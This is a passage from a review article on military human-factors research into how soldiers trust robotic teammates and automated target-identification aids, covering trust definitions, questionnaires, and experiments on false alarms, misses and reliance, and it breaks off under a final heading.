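# Soldier trust in robotic teammates: what human-robot teaming experiments have found

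## What trust in a robot means and how experiments measure it

Soldier trust in robotic teammates is a topic in military human-factors research, which studies how people and equipment work together. Since about 2000, army laboratories and their university partners have run experiments in which a robot or computer program spots targets, plans a route or recommends an action, and a person decides whether to go along with it. The machines make mistakes, often ones the experimenters planned. Researchers want to know when people follow good or bad advice, and which features of the person, machine or display affect that decision. Much of this work takes place in simulators, often with students in place of soldiers.

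*Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) begins with an imagined patrol. A squad is on a routine reconnaissance mission in woodland with an unmanned ground vehicle. A small display on one soldier's body armour flashes with a message from the vehicle that mortar fire has recently hit the path ahead and that another path is sheltered by a rock ledge. The soldier motions the squad onto the sheltered path, and they complete the mission safely.

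The vehicle in this story is right, but the soldier cannot know that when deciding what to do. Its sensors might have mistaken old craters for new ones, and the detour would then waste time or lead the squad somewhere worse. Ignoring a true warning could get people killed. The vehicle is an agent, meaning a robot or program that observes, plans and recommends or acts towards a goal. How the soldier responds to its warning depends partly on trust.

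### Trust as an attitude

Boyce and colleagues take their definition of trust from Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review that draws on research about trust both between people and in machines. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Both conditions matter. A soldier who could see the whole path would have little need to trust the vehicle, and a student at a desk is barely vulnerable, being in no danger from mortar fire.

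Earlier writers had defined trust as an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable, or the act of depending on someone. Lee and See defined it as an attitude to keep it separate from behaviour. They borrowed a framework from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. The soldier on patrol may believe that the vehicle has usually been right, therefore trust it and intend to take its route, but not take it because the squad comes under fire first. In Lee and See's own examples, an operator has no time to engage the automation, or finds that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload (the mental effort a task demands), self-confidence and situation awareness (perceiving and understanding one's surroundings and anticipating what comes next) also affect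 behaviour. Trust therefore influences what people do with a machine but does not determine it, which is a large part of why trust is hard to measure.

Lee and See describe three bases on which trust can rest:

- **Performance** is what the machine does: its record, its reliability and how predictable it is. For the patrol vehicle, this would be how many of its earlier warnings proved right.
- **Process** is how the machine works, and whether its methods suit the situation. A soldier who knows that the vehicle finds craters by camera can guess that it will do badly in deep shade.
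- **Purpose** is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it for that. A vehicle that engineers designed to find fast roads for trucks is a poor judge of cover for people on foot.

Trust that rests on only one of these can be volatile. A soldier who knows only the vehicle's record cannot interpret its first failure, but one who also knows about the camera can attribute the failure to shade and keep trusting the vehicle in open ground. This is one reason the Army is interested in transparency, which is how well an interface helps a person understand an agent's intent, reasoning, expected results and uncertainty. The Army Research Laboratory's SAT model, a scheme for deciding what an agent should display, is based partly on Lee and See's recommendations.

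### Use, misuse and disuse

The standard terms for how people use automation come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). They defined use as voluntarily switching automation on or off, misuse as relying on it too much, disuse as neglecting it, and abuse as designers or managers automating a function without considering the effect on the people left running the system. They argued that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and that designers often cause them by setting an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the danger is. The Army Research Laboratory adopted these terms early, in *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), which starts from the observation that operators often underuse automated aids and often rely on them too much.

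Lee and See tied these behaviours to trust. Calibrated trust matches the machine's abilities. Overtrust exceeds them and can lead to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty automated navigation system carry the ship off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Trust that falls short of the machine's abilities can lead to disuse. Lee and See give the example of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

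The word "reliance" causes confusion across this literature because researchers define it differently. Lee and See use it for acting on automation in general. Researchers who study alarms use it only for taking no precaution when no alert sounds, and call acting on an alert "compliance". "Dependence" covers both compliance and this narrower kind of reliance.

### Four outcomes, and why the acceptance rate hides them

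A robot's advice can be correct or incorrect, and a soldier can accept it or reject it.

| | Soldier accepts | Soldier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is correct** | Correct acceptance | Wrong rejection (the mark of disuse) |
| **Advice is incorrect** | Wrong acceptance (the mark of overtrust) | Correct rejection |

An experiment that records only how often people accept a robot's advice misses the most important distinction, between accepting correct advice and accepting false advice. Suppose a robot gives 100 warnings, of which 70 are correct and 30 are false. Two soldiers who each accept 70 warnings have the same acceptance rate, even if one accepts more false warnings than the other.

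| | Soldier A | Soldier B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings accepted (of 70) | 66 | 49 |
| False warnings accepted (of 30) | 4 | 21 |
| Overall acceptance rate | 70% | 70% |
| Wrong rejections | 4 | 21 |
| Wrong acceptances | 4 | 21 |
| Right decisions (of 100) | 92 | 58 |

Soldier A accepts 94% of the correct warnings and 13% of the false ones. Soldier B accepts 70% of both kinds, so B's choices don't depend on whether the robot is right. B would have done better by accepting every warning, which would have produced 70 right decisions.

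B's trust lacks what Lee and See call specificity, which means changing with the machine's ability from one function to another and from one moment to the next. B still looks calibrated, because the robot is right 70% of the time and B follows it 70% of the time. A's trust does have specificity, so A must have some cue to when the robot is right, perhaps a glimpse of the ground or a display that shows how likely the robot is to be right. Without such a cue, nobody could do what A does, however sensible their general attitude to robots.

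The two kinds of error also differ in how much harm they do. If ignoring a true mortar warning is a hundred times as bad as making a needless detour, a squad with no other information should follow a robot that is right only one time in ten, even though it would wrongly accept nine warnings for every correct one. Wrong acceptances are therefore evidence of overtrust only when the stakes are clear, and in a laboratory the stakes depend on how serious the participants think each error is.

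### Trust questionnaires

Most researchers measure trust by asking people how much they trust the machine. The review *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* covered 33 studies, including civilian ones. Of these, 24 used only self-report, seven combined it with another measure, and two measured only behaviour.

The best-known instrument is the scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024) describe its development in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*. Jian and colleagues collected words that describe trust and distrust, then had people rate how closely each word related to one or the other. The trust and distrust ratings were strongly negatively correlated, so Jian and colleagues concluded that distrust is the low end of trust. Their questionnaire has seven statements about trust and five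 about distrust, each rated from 1 to 7. The researcher reverses the distrust ratings, so that a 7 becomes a 1, and adds all the ratings to get a total between 12 and 84.

That sum is open to question. Wright and colleagues pooled 503 completed questionnaires from six Army Research Laboratory experiments. In each experiment, people worked with an agent to find targets and supervised a vehicle in a simulated environment. The answers fell into two related groups, trust and distrust, as they had in an earlier study of 60 students. A single total can therefore hide a real difference. Someone who gives every trust item a 6 and every distrust item a 5 scores 57, with high trust but also considerable distrust. Someone who gives every trust item a 4, four distrust items a 2 and the fifth a 3 also scores 57, with moderate trust and little distrust. These two people would probably respond differently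 to a robot's next warning.

Kristin Schaefer's 2013 human-robot trust scale expresses trust as a percentage. In the shortened version that Boyce and colleagues used, people answer 14 questions by estimating what percentage of the time the robot will act in the desired way. They answer after seeing a picture of the robot and again after the experiment, so the first score measures the trust they had beforehand.

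Boyce and colleagues gave both scales to the same 45 students, who each watched one of three displays of a simulated squad robot. On an 11-item adaptation of the Jian scale, the change in trust over the session differed significantly between displays (p = 0.045). Average trust rose from 57.2 to 60.7 in the group that saw the robot's status and its surroundings, and fell slightly in the other two groups. On Schaefer's scale, the difference between displays was not significant (p = 0.677), although the same group's average rose from 75.3 to 79.0. With 15 people per group, this is weak evidence that one scale is better than the other, but it shows that the choice of questionnaire can determine whether an experiment finds an effect on trust.

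The scales appear to measure different things. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, compared the Jian scale with a questionnaire that one of them, Eric Chancey, had published with colleagues in 2017, based on Lee and See's performance, process and purpose. They found the two only weakly related. Researchers who alter a validated questionnaire can also undo its validation, as the *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) of the Jian scale points out. In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) at the Army's Armaments Center consider both the Jian and Schaefer scales too general to measure trust in weapons in battle.

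### Behaviour and workload

The alternative is to watch what people do. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, list five behavioural measures that an earlier review rated highly for Army aviation medicine:

- taking up the automation's recommendations;
- handing it a task that one could do by hand;
- overriding it, even when it is accurate;
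- leaving it alone, even when it makes mistakes;
- the time a person takes to act after a prompt or alert.

The first four measures fit in the two-by-two table if the experimenter knows whether the machine was right each time. Response time is harder to interpret because a quick acceptance may come from trust or hurry, and a slow one from doubt or confusion about the display.

Checking a robot's advice, for example by looking at its camera image before following its warning, falls between accepting the advice on trust and rejecting it. Eye trackers can detect some of this checking by recording how long a person looks at the robot's recommendation and how long at the evidence for it, but they cannot show why the person looked. Ranes and colleagues recorded gaze, pupil size and heart activity, but kept the data for later work on workload and perceived risk. They argue that the physiological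 measures suited to aviation indicate stress better than trust because those measures track arousal.

Experiments need to measure workload separately from trust, because a busy person may accept a robot's advice simply for lack of time to check it. The usual tool is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire people fill in after a task. The version in *Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) has six questions, which cover mental activity, physical activity, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how successful people think they were. If acceptance and workload scores rise together, greater trust is only one possible explanation.

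### Why a trust score cannot show calibration

Calibration is how well a person's trust matches a machine's ability, and a questionnaire measures only the trust. A Jian score of 57 might be too high for one robot and too low for another, and nobody can say what score would be right for a robot that is correct 70% of the time. Schaefer's percentages come closer to measuring calibration, since a researcher can compare an expected 75% with an actual 70%. But that comparison concerns only average reliability. Soldiers A and B could both correctly write down 70%, and B would still follow 21 false warnings.

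A person's trust score may also not match their behaviour. Ranes and colleagues had 17 Army aviators fly four short simulated trials with automation that was 70% or 90% reliable, and gave them the Jian questionnaire after each one. The scores did not predict how long the aviators left the automation on. Seventeen people are too few to rule out a modest link, but Lee and See's chain from attitude to behaviour would predict this result when a task is demanding.

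Hartzler and co-workers, however, had participants report their trust during the task and found that behaviour indicating high trust was more common when reported trust was high. The timing of the reports may explain part of the difference. Ficke, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Measurement of Trust Dynamics in Human-Agent Teams*, list faulty recall and people's wish to give acceptable answers among the weaknesses of self-report. A questionnaire at the end of a trial also reduces every rise and fall in trust to one number. Asking more often has a drawback too if people must stop the task to answer.

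A questionnaire also has to be sensitive, meaning that its score changes when trust does. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025, with a corrigendum in the same proceedings) examines this problem for teams that include autonomous agents. The study responds to a concern that existing surveys, which researchers developed for trust between people or trust in automation, may miss what is particular to a mixed team. If they do, an unchanged score in a teaming experiment could mean either that trust stayed the same or that the questions failed to detect a change. *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a report on a simulated gunnery exercise with a robotic vehicle, likewise concludes that self-report and ratings of team performance do not fully capture trust within a team, and recommends using several methods together.

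### Who runs the research

Much of this work comes from the US Army Research Laboratory, often with the University of Central Florida, whose researchers co-wrote both the squad-robot experiment and the re-examination of the Jian scale. The US Military Academy at West Point has also taken part. The laboratory now also builds measurement tools, including software that combines questionnaires with analysis of how team members communicate (Neubauer, Fitzhugh and colleagues, 2023, *Human-Autonomy Teaming (HAT3) Trust Toolkit Software Development Documentation and User Guide*). In 2023 the Pentagon set up a Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation. Canadian and Australian defence research agencies also work in this area. In Australia, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that military human-robot interaction needs knowledge that civilian robotics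 cannot supply.

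## Combat identification aids and distrust after visible errors

Armies want identification aids mainly because soldiers sometimes shoot their own side. In *Who Goes There* (1993), the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment described friendly fire as an important and underestimated cause of combat deaths. The office thought friendly fire would probably never disappear, but that better identification technology, communication and training could reduce it. An identification aid advises a soldier about a figure in view, and the soldier decides whether to shoot.

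### A detector for camouflaged soldiers

The Army Research Laboratory's early experiments tested a simpler task, detecting whether anyone was there at all. In a study reported in 2001, Mary Dzindolet of Cameron University in Oklahoma, Linda Pierce of the laboratory and others showed students about 200 photographs of the terrain at Fort Sill, an Army post, each for about three-quarters of a second. About half the photographs contained one soldier, sometimes in plain view and sometimes well camouflaged. The researchers told the students that a computer routine, the "contrast detector", scanned each picture for contrasts that suggested a human being. The word "present" with a red circle meant that the routine had probably found a soldier, and "absent" with a green circle meant that it probably had not. Students then gave their own answer, with no time limit, and rated their confidence. The researchers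 told them to treat a false alarm and a miss as equally serious.

Dzindolet's group published the first of these experiments in *Military Psychology* in 2001, as *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*. Ninety-one students viewed 226 slides, either unaided or with a detector that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. The students learned the detector's accuracy early on but got no running feedback about its errors. Their probability of error was 0.27 when the detector was wrong and 0.13 when it was right. The researchers concluded that misuse was more common than disuse, regardless of the detector's accuracy.

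That conclusion depends on how one counts errors. When a detector is right 90% of the time, its user has nine chances to reject good advice for every chance to accept bad advice. The table applies the probabilities of these two errors to 200 slides at each level of accuracy.

| Detector's accuracy | Errors if a student always followed it | Wrong acceptances | Wrong rejections | Student's total errors |
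|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 5.4 | 23.4 | 28.8 |
| 75% | 50 | 13.5 | 19.5 | 33.0 |
| 60% | 80 | 21.6 | 15.6 | 37.2 |

With the best detector, wrong rejections outnumber wrong acceptances by more than four to one, and a student would do better to follow it every time. With the worst, students avoid more than half of its errors by using their own judgement. These counts are approximate because they assume that the averages hold at each level of accuracy, and because the researchers estimated error from confidence ratings, as the chance that a student ranks an empty slide above one with a soldier in it. Students miss well-hidden soldiers even when unaided, so some of the errors on slides where the detector was wrong would have happened without it.

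### Preferring one's own answers to a better detector's

In a second set of experiments, students saw the detector's answer only after making their own decision. At the end, they chose whether to earn coupons based on their own decisions or the detector's, with 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct decision in ten randomly chosen trials. Before choosing, some were told how many errors they and the detector had made. Even among students who learned that the detector had done far better than they had, 81% chose their own decisions. In a related study by Moes and co-workers, 67% of students ignored an aid that had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials.

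Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the contrast with the first experiment to automation bias, Mosier and Skitka's term for using an automated cue in place of one's own search for information. The detector's answer can save a person the effort of looking hard only if it appears first. However, the two designs differ in more than the order of events, which weakens the comparison. Students in the first experiment decided slide by slide and could rely on the detector when they felt unsure, while those in the second made one all-or-nothing choice about whether their own record or the detector's would earn them coupons.

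The students' written reasons suggest that the second choice was partly about something other than accuracy. In one experiment, 23% wrote that they trusted the detector less than themselves, but others felt that they ought to earn their own reward. Among students whose aid was another person's answers, 44% gave a moral reason like this, compared with 17% of those with an automated aid. The money at stake was also small. A student who was right on 80% of slides could expect $4.00 from ten trials, compared with $4.50 from a detector that was right on 90%. Giving up 50 cents to have one's own work count could be reasonable, so the 81% is weaker evidence of distrust than it looks. In another experiment by the group, disuse fell when students learned of the detector's superior record after each trial, at the end, or both.

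Dzindolet and colleagues proposed that people compare how reliable they think the aid is with how reliable they think they are. If so, making an aid more accurate will not increase their reliance on it unless they come to see it as more accurate than themselves, and people often overestimate their own accuracy. Dzindolet and colleagues also predicted that high stakes would make people try harder and use automation less, so disuse might be the larger problem in combat. In support, they cited interviews in which some Gulf War soldiers reported turning off their automated systems. Their experiments could not test the prediction because the stakes were only cafeteria coupons.

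### High expectations and visible errors

Low expectations of machines cannot explain the students' choices. Before seeing any slides, students predicted how many errors their aid would make in 200 trials. Half expected help from the detector and half expected to see the previous participant's answers, and the researchers warned both groups that the aid was not perfect. On average, students predicted 14 errors for the detector (93% accuracy) and 46 for the person (77% accuracy).

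Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) reported three experiments with nearly 275 students in *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task*. The students tended to rely on themselves, and they underused automated aids more than human ones even though they expected more of the automated aids. The researchers attributed this to a "perfect automation" schema, the belief that machines are nearly faultless. Under this schema, people expect errors from other people but take a machine's error as a sign that something is wrong with it.

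Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, studied this loss of trust in three further studies with Cameron students and the Fort Sill slides. The students at first considered the detector trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable versions of it, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. Students given the explanation trusted the detector more and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

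Errors may weigh so heavily partly because people do not see a representative sample of them. In a hypothetical set of 200 slides, half easy and half hard, a student gets every easy slide and 60 of the hard ones right, for a total of 160. The detector gets 90 of each right, for a total of 180. On ten easy slides, the student can clearly see whether a soldier is present and sees the detector get it wrong. On the 40 hard slides that the student gets wrong, the detector is usually right, but the student cannot know this without feedback. The detector therefore seems prone to silly mistakes, even though it is more accurate than the student. This would also explain why a running tally of results reduced disuse.

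An explanation instead gives a reason for the aid's errors, for example that the detector searches for contrasts and a shadow sometimes has a human outline. The student can then attribute an error to a known weakness, like the soldier who knows about the patrol vehicle's camera. But the explanation does little to help the student tell which answers are wrong, especially after a glimpse of less than a second. It therefore tends to make people accept more advice, good and bad, which reduces disuse of good aids but causes overtrust in poor ones. If it persuaded the student in the example to follow the detector on every slide, the student would get 20 more answers right. If the detector were right only 60% of the time, following it on every slide would instead give the student 40 fewer right answers.

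People do not always abandon automation after it makes visible errors. Lee and Moray had people run a simulated orange-juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days, with a subsystem that failed periodically. Dzindolet and colleagues note that the operators rarely switched between manual and automatic control within a session, even after failures. In experiments by Parasuraman, Singh and their co-workers, people who had to fly two flight tasks by hand monitored a third, automated task too little. This happened when the automation's accuracy was constant, whether at 87.5% or 56.25%, but not when it alternated between the two. Busy operators may not notice errors, whereas the Fort Sill students only had to judge one picture at a time.

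### What an "unknown" signal means

Canadian researchers studied a more realistic device, with an interrogator on each soldier's rifle and a transponder on the helmet. The interrogator sends a query, and a valid reply identifies the target as a friend. If no reply comes, the signal is "unknown", because the target could be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder is missing, broken or blocked. A "friend" signal is therefore much more informative than an "unknown" one.

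How likely an "unknown" is to be an enemy depends on the device and also on who is in the area. Leaving civilians aside, and assuming that enemies never send a valid reply, the probability is

enemies ÷ (enemies + friends whose transponders fail to reply).

The table works this out for 100 people whom a soldier might meet. The numbers are illustrative.

| Enemies | Friends | Friends' transponders that fail | "Unknown" signals | Chance that an "unknown" is an enemy |
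|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 10 (20%) | 60 | 83% |
| 50 | 50 | 25 (50%) | 75 | 67% |
| 20 | 80 | 16 (20%) | 36 | 56% |
| 10 | 90 | 18 (20%) | 28 | 36% |

The equipment is identical in the first, third and fourth rows, but an "unknown" changes from very probably an enemy to more likely a friend. Civilians further lower the chance that an "unknown" is an enemy. With 20 enemies, 50 friends and 30 civilians, and a fifth of transponders failing, only one "unknown" in three is an enemy.

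A soldier also sees evidence such as a uniform or the shape of a weapon, and the signal should change how strong that evidence needs to be. If shooting a friend and letting an enemy go were equally bad, a soldier in the first row should fire unless what they see favours "friend" by more than five to one, and a soldier in the last row should hold fire unless it favours "enemy" by nearly two to one. If shooting a friend is ten times as bad, the evidence for "enemy" has to be stronger than two to one in the first row and 18 to one in the last.

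### Telling soldiers how reliable the aid is

In 2009, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands measured dependence on a combat identification aid using response bias, the amount of evidence a person demands before calling a target an enemy. They compared each person's bias with and without the aid as its reliability changed. Agreement with the aid would not have been a valid measure, because a participant who shoots at an "unknown" may have recognised an enemy uniform and ignored the signal. Half of the 24 participants knew the aid's reliability, and the other half had to work it out from experience. Those who knew it adjusted their bias to it more appropriately.

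In the same experiment, trust in the signal correlated with how reliable people believed the aid to be and with how much they depended on it, but belief and dependence were not directly correlated. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), the closing report of the Canadian defence research project on the subject, similarly concluded from the project's experiments that users' trust guided their use of the aid, though that trust was not necessarily well calibrated.

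The project's researchers also varied how the aid displayed its reliability. According to Bryant, people relied on the aid more appropriately when one display combined the reliability information with the identification signal than when the two were separate. When the reliability appeared as a graphic that visibly degraded, participants' sensitivity, or ability to tell one kind of target from another, also improved. The gain in sensitivity is more surprising, since a reliability figure adds no information about the particular person in the sights. Perhaps a graphic is quicker to read than a number, which leaves more time to look at the target. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson published further work on such displays in 2011.

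This assumes that somebody knows the right figure to display. In a laboratory, the experimenter decides how many targets are enemies and can calculate exactly how likely an "unknown" target is to be one. On patrol, the mix changes from one street to the next, and as the table shows, a figure that was right in one place can be badly wrong in another. An out-of-date figure would then mislead the soldiers who follow it most closely.

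Hollands later worked on automatic target detection, in which software marks possible targets for the person aiming. He told Motherboard in *Can soldiers trust guns that tell them where to shoot* that participants who knew of the detector's bias were more likely to identify targets in line with it. They also detected targets much better with the software than without it, whatever its bias. The first result shows that disclosing the bias changes how people identify targets, but not that it makes them more accurate. Following a biased detector helps only when the bias matches the targets actually present.

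*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, a Virginia Tech thesis, tested 12 soldiers using the M16A2 rifle with an identification system that was 100% or 60% reliable, under three levels of visibility. Reliability had a large effect on how many friendly targets the soldiers engaged (p < 0.001), and that effect varied with visibility. Neither factor significantly changed how many threats they missed, although 12 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Using the system added no practical delay to their shots.

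### Later tests of feedback and warnings

Recent experiments with other tasks have found the same underuse of good aids. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) tested whether people would use a diagnostic aid less efficiently as it became more reliable or as their own task became harder. Its 127 participants made decisions with and without the aid. According to the paper's full title, people used aids less efficiently as the aids became more useful. Similarly, in the Fort Sill calculations, students with the 90% detector lost the most by not simply following it.

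Attempts to correct people's trust directly have been less successful than the early work on feedback would suggest. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) found that giving people feedback on how well their trust was calibrated did not make their use of an automated adviser more accurate, nor did it add to the benefit of making the adviser more transparent. Dzindolet's students received a different kind of feedback, a count of the detector's errors and their own.

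General warnings may even make people perform worse. Ingrid Scharlau and colleagues asked people to classify geometric shapes, and to judge whether images were real or AI-generated, with advice from an AI system that became less accurate during the experiment. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, published by TRR 318, the German research centre behind the study, reports that urging participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it. A warning that an aid sometimes errs gives people a reason to reject more of its advice but does not help them identify which advice is wrong.

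## Target-recognition alerts that raise false alarms or miss targets

Aided target recognition (AiTR) software searches the surroundings and alerts a gunner or observer to possible targets, so it affects where people look. The identification aids in the Canadian experiments, by contrast, gave advice about a figure the soldier was already looking at. AiTR can give an alert when there is no target (a false alarm) or fail to give one when there is a target (a miss).

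### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of telling signals from background noise, explains why an imperfect detector cannot avoid both misses and false alarms. Suppose the software scores each place it scans by how much that place resembles an enemy soldier. Places with a soldier score higher on average, but some bushes score higher than some well-hidden soldiers. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average scores for places with and without a soldier, measured in standard deviations. The threshold is the score above which the alarm sounds. Better sensors and software raise sensitivity, but the threshold is a setting, and lowering it catches more soldiers while also causing more false alarms.

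If both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width, and empty places score zero on average, then

share of targets detected = Φ(d′ − c)

share of empty places that raise an alarm = Φ(−c)

where c is the threshold and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The table applies this to an illustrative detector with a d′ of 2 that scans 1,000 places, 10 of which hold a target. The last column shows the same detector where 500 of the places hold one.

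| Threshold | Targets detected (of 10) | False alarms (of 990) | Chance that an alarm is true | Same, with 500 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (c = 0) | 9.8 | 495 | 2% | 66% |
| Middle (c = 1) | 8.4 | 157 | 5% | 84% |
| High (c = 2) | 5.0 | 23 | 18% | 96% |

At the middle threshold, the detector correctly classifies 84% of targets and 84% of empty places. But with 99 empty places for every target, only one alarm in 20 is true. A much better detector, with a d′ of 3, could catch the same 84% of targets with 23 false alarms per 1,000 places, and nearly three in four of its alarms would still be false.

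Real alarm systems have this problem too. Wickens and Colcombe write in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* that designers usually set thresholds low because they assume a miss is worse than a false alarm. In some systems that warn air traffic controllers of collisions, they add, well over half the alarms may be false. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide when targets are rare, because a detector that never sounded would be correct at 99% of the 1,000 places.

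### Compliance and reliance

In papers published in 2001 and 2004, Joachim Meyer introduced the distinction between complying with an alert and relying on its silence. A gunner who complies turns to look where the alarm points, while one who relies on the aid stops searching and does other work until the alarm sounds.

Meyer's distinction implies that false alarms should reduce compliance, so that people answer alarms slowly or not at all (the "cry wolf" effect). Misses should reduce reliance, so that people search for targets themselves and their other work suffers. Both responses would be sensible. For example, if an aid never misses, people can depend on its silence no matter how many false alarms it raises.

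In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) used a simulated drone and an eye tracker to test how false alarms and misses affect pilots. As predicted, false alarms hurt the task the alert was meant to help, and misses hurt the pilots' other tasks more. But frequent false alarms also drew the pilots' eyes away from other work and to the gauges the alert was based on, an effect predicted only for misses. The experiment was too small to be conclusive.

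### A gunner who also operates a robot

The Army studied alerts because it was planning a tank with a crew of three and a robot, but with nobody assigned to operate the robot. In a computer model of the crew's workload, the gunner seemed the best choice because he was overloaded least often, although he sometimes stopped searching for enemies to attend to the robot. Jessie Chen of the Army Research Laboratory then led three experiments in which people worked as both gunner and robot operator. Chen reports in *Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks* that adding the robot cut the gunner's detection of targets by about 30%. Perfectly reliable alerts raised detection again, to over 84%. But with the alerts, which did not mark civilians, the 20 students in that experiment noticed only 28% of the civilians, compared with 45% without alerts.

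In the third experiment, reported in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance* (2008) and in a 2009 journal version, Chen and Terrence made the alerts unreliable. Twenty-four students each completed three drives of about 15 minutes in a simulated tank. On each drive they passed 10 enemy soldiers, whom they had to shoot, and 10 civilians, whom they had to report. When the aid signalled an enemy, one of eight vibrators in a belt buzzed on the side of the body facing the signalled direction, and a red dot appeared beside a diagram of the tank.

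Meanwhile, the students looked for other targets through the robot's camera and answered a spoken question every 33 seconds. The robot task changed from drive to drive. In one drive, they only watched the robot's video. In another, the robot drove itself, and they also examined still images and marked targets on a map. In the hardest, they steered the robot with a joystick.

Half the students had an aid prone to false alarms, and the other half had one prone to misses. Both aids were right 60% of the time, and the students knew the cues were unreliable. The first four rows of the table give the aids' signals in each drive, and the other rows are derived from them.

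| | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm, enemy present | 10 | 2 |
| Alarm, no enemy | 8 | 0 |
| Silence, enemy present | 0 | 8 |
| Silence, no enemy | 2 | 10 |
| Chance that an alarm is true | 56% | 100% |
| Chance that a silence is true | 100% | 56% |
| Enemies found by depending on the aid alone | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The two aids are mirror images, so they have equal sensitivity but opposite thresholds. Their sensitivity is low, with a d′ of about 0.8 when each zero is counted as half an error, as is customary. A student with the false-alarm-prone aid would do best to check every alarm, even though eight will be false, and otherwise concentrate on the robot. A student with the miss-prone aid should respond immediately to both alarms but otherwise search as if there were no aid.

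The next table gives the average results, as the percentage of targets detected or questions answered correctly.

| | False alarms: video only | False alarms: self-driving | False alarms: steering | Misses: video only | Misses: self-driving | Misses: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemies near the tank | 78 | 55 | 64 | 61 | 53 | 50 |
| Civilians near the tank | 33 | 44 | 32 | 58 | 47 | 41 |
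| Targets seen through the robot | 91 | 64 | 77 | 91 | 74 | 64 |
| Spoken questions | 80 | 77 | 78 | 87 | 81 | 81 |

Neither group relied blindly on its aid. Over the three drives, students with the false-alarm-prone aid detected 66% of the enemies, so they failed to find a third of those the aid had pointed out. Students with the miss-prone aid detected 55%, nearly three times as many as it had signalled. The difference between the two groups' detection rates was not statistically significant.

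With civilians, the order was reversed, at 36% with false alarms and 49% with misses, though this difference was also not significant. Students who knew that the aid might miss enemies seem to have watched the surroundings more closely. The prediction about other work held only for the hardest robot task. Students steering the robot found significantly fewer targets through it when their gunnery aid was prone to misses.

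### Attentional control decides which error hurts more

Chen and Terrence also split the students into high and low groups using a 21-item questionnaire on attentional control, in which people rate their own ability to focus and to switch attention between tasks. The better aid for detecting enemies depended on the group (p < 0.05). The averages below combine the three drives.

| Enemies detected | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
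|---|---|---|
| Low attentional control | 73% | 50% |
| High attentional control | 60% | 62% |

Chen and Terrence concluded that misses did more harm to people low in attentional control and false alarms did more harm to people high in it. The averages clearly support only the first conclusion. Chen later wrote that the high group detected enemies about equally well whether the aid was prone to misses or false alarms. False alarms hurt this group's performance in the robot task and in noticing civilians. The evidence about civilians is weaker than Chen and Terrence suggest, because they report the interaction as significant at the 0.05 level, but their F value, 3.6 with 1 and 16 degrees of freedom, corresponds to a p of about 0.08.

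The groups were also very small. The analysis divided 24 people into eight cells by aid, attentional control and spatial ability (skill at picturing shapes and directions), and two of the cells had one person each. One of those two people found every enemy on all three drives. Without that person, the low group's average with false alarms drops from 73% to 66%. That is still well above 50%, so the finding about misses seems more reliable than the finding about false alarms.

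Chen and Terrence suggest that people who struggle with several tasks at once have to depend on an aid, while people who multitask easily prefer to rely on their own ability. Yet the two groups gave the aid similar ratings on a version of the Jian trust questionnaire, and Chen infers that such ratings may not reflect how people use automation.

In the low group with the miss-prone aid, detection fell from 60% when students only watched the robot's video to 40% when they also steered the robot, while the high group stayed between 60% and 64%. Chen attributes the fall to overreliance that grew with workload. But people who divide their attention poorly would probably find fewer enemies when busy even without an aid, and the experiment had no unaided condition to test this. If that explains the fall, the similar trust ratings are not surprising. Even at 40%, these students found twice as many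 enemies as the aid signalled, so they were not relying on it alone.

### When false alarms also damage reliance

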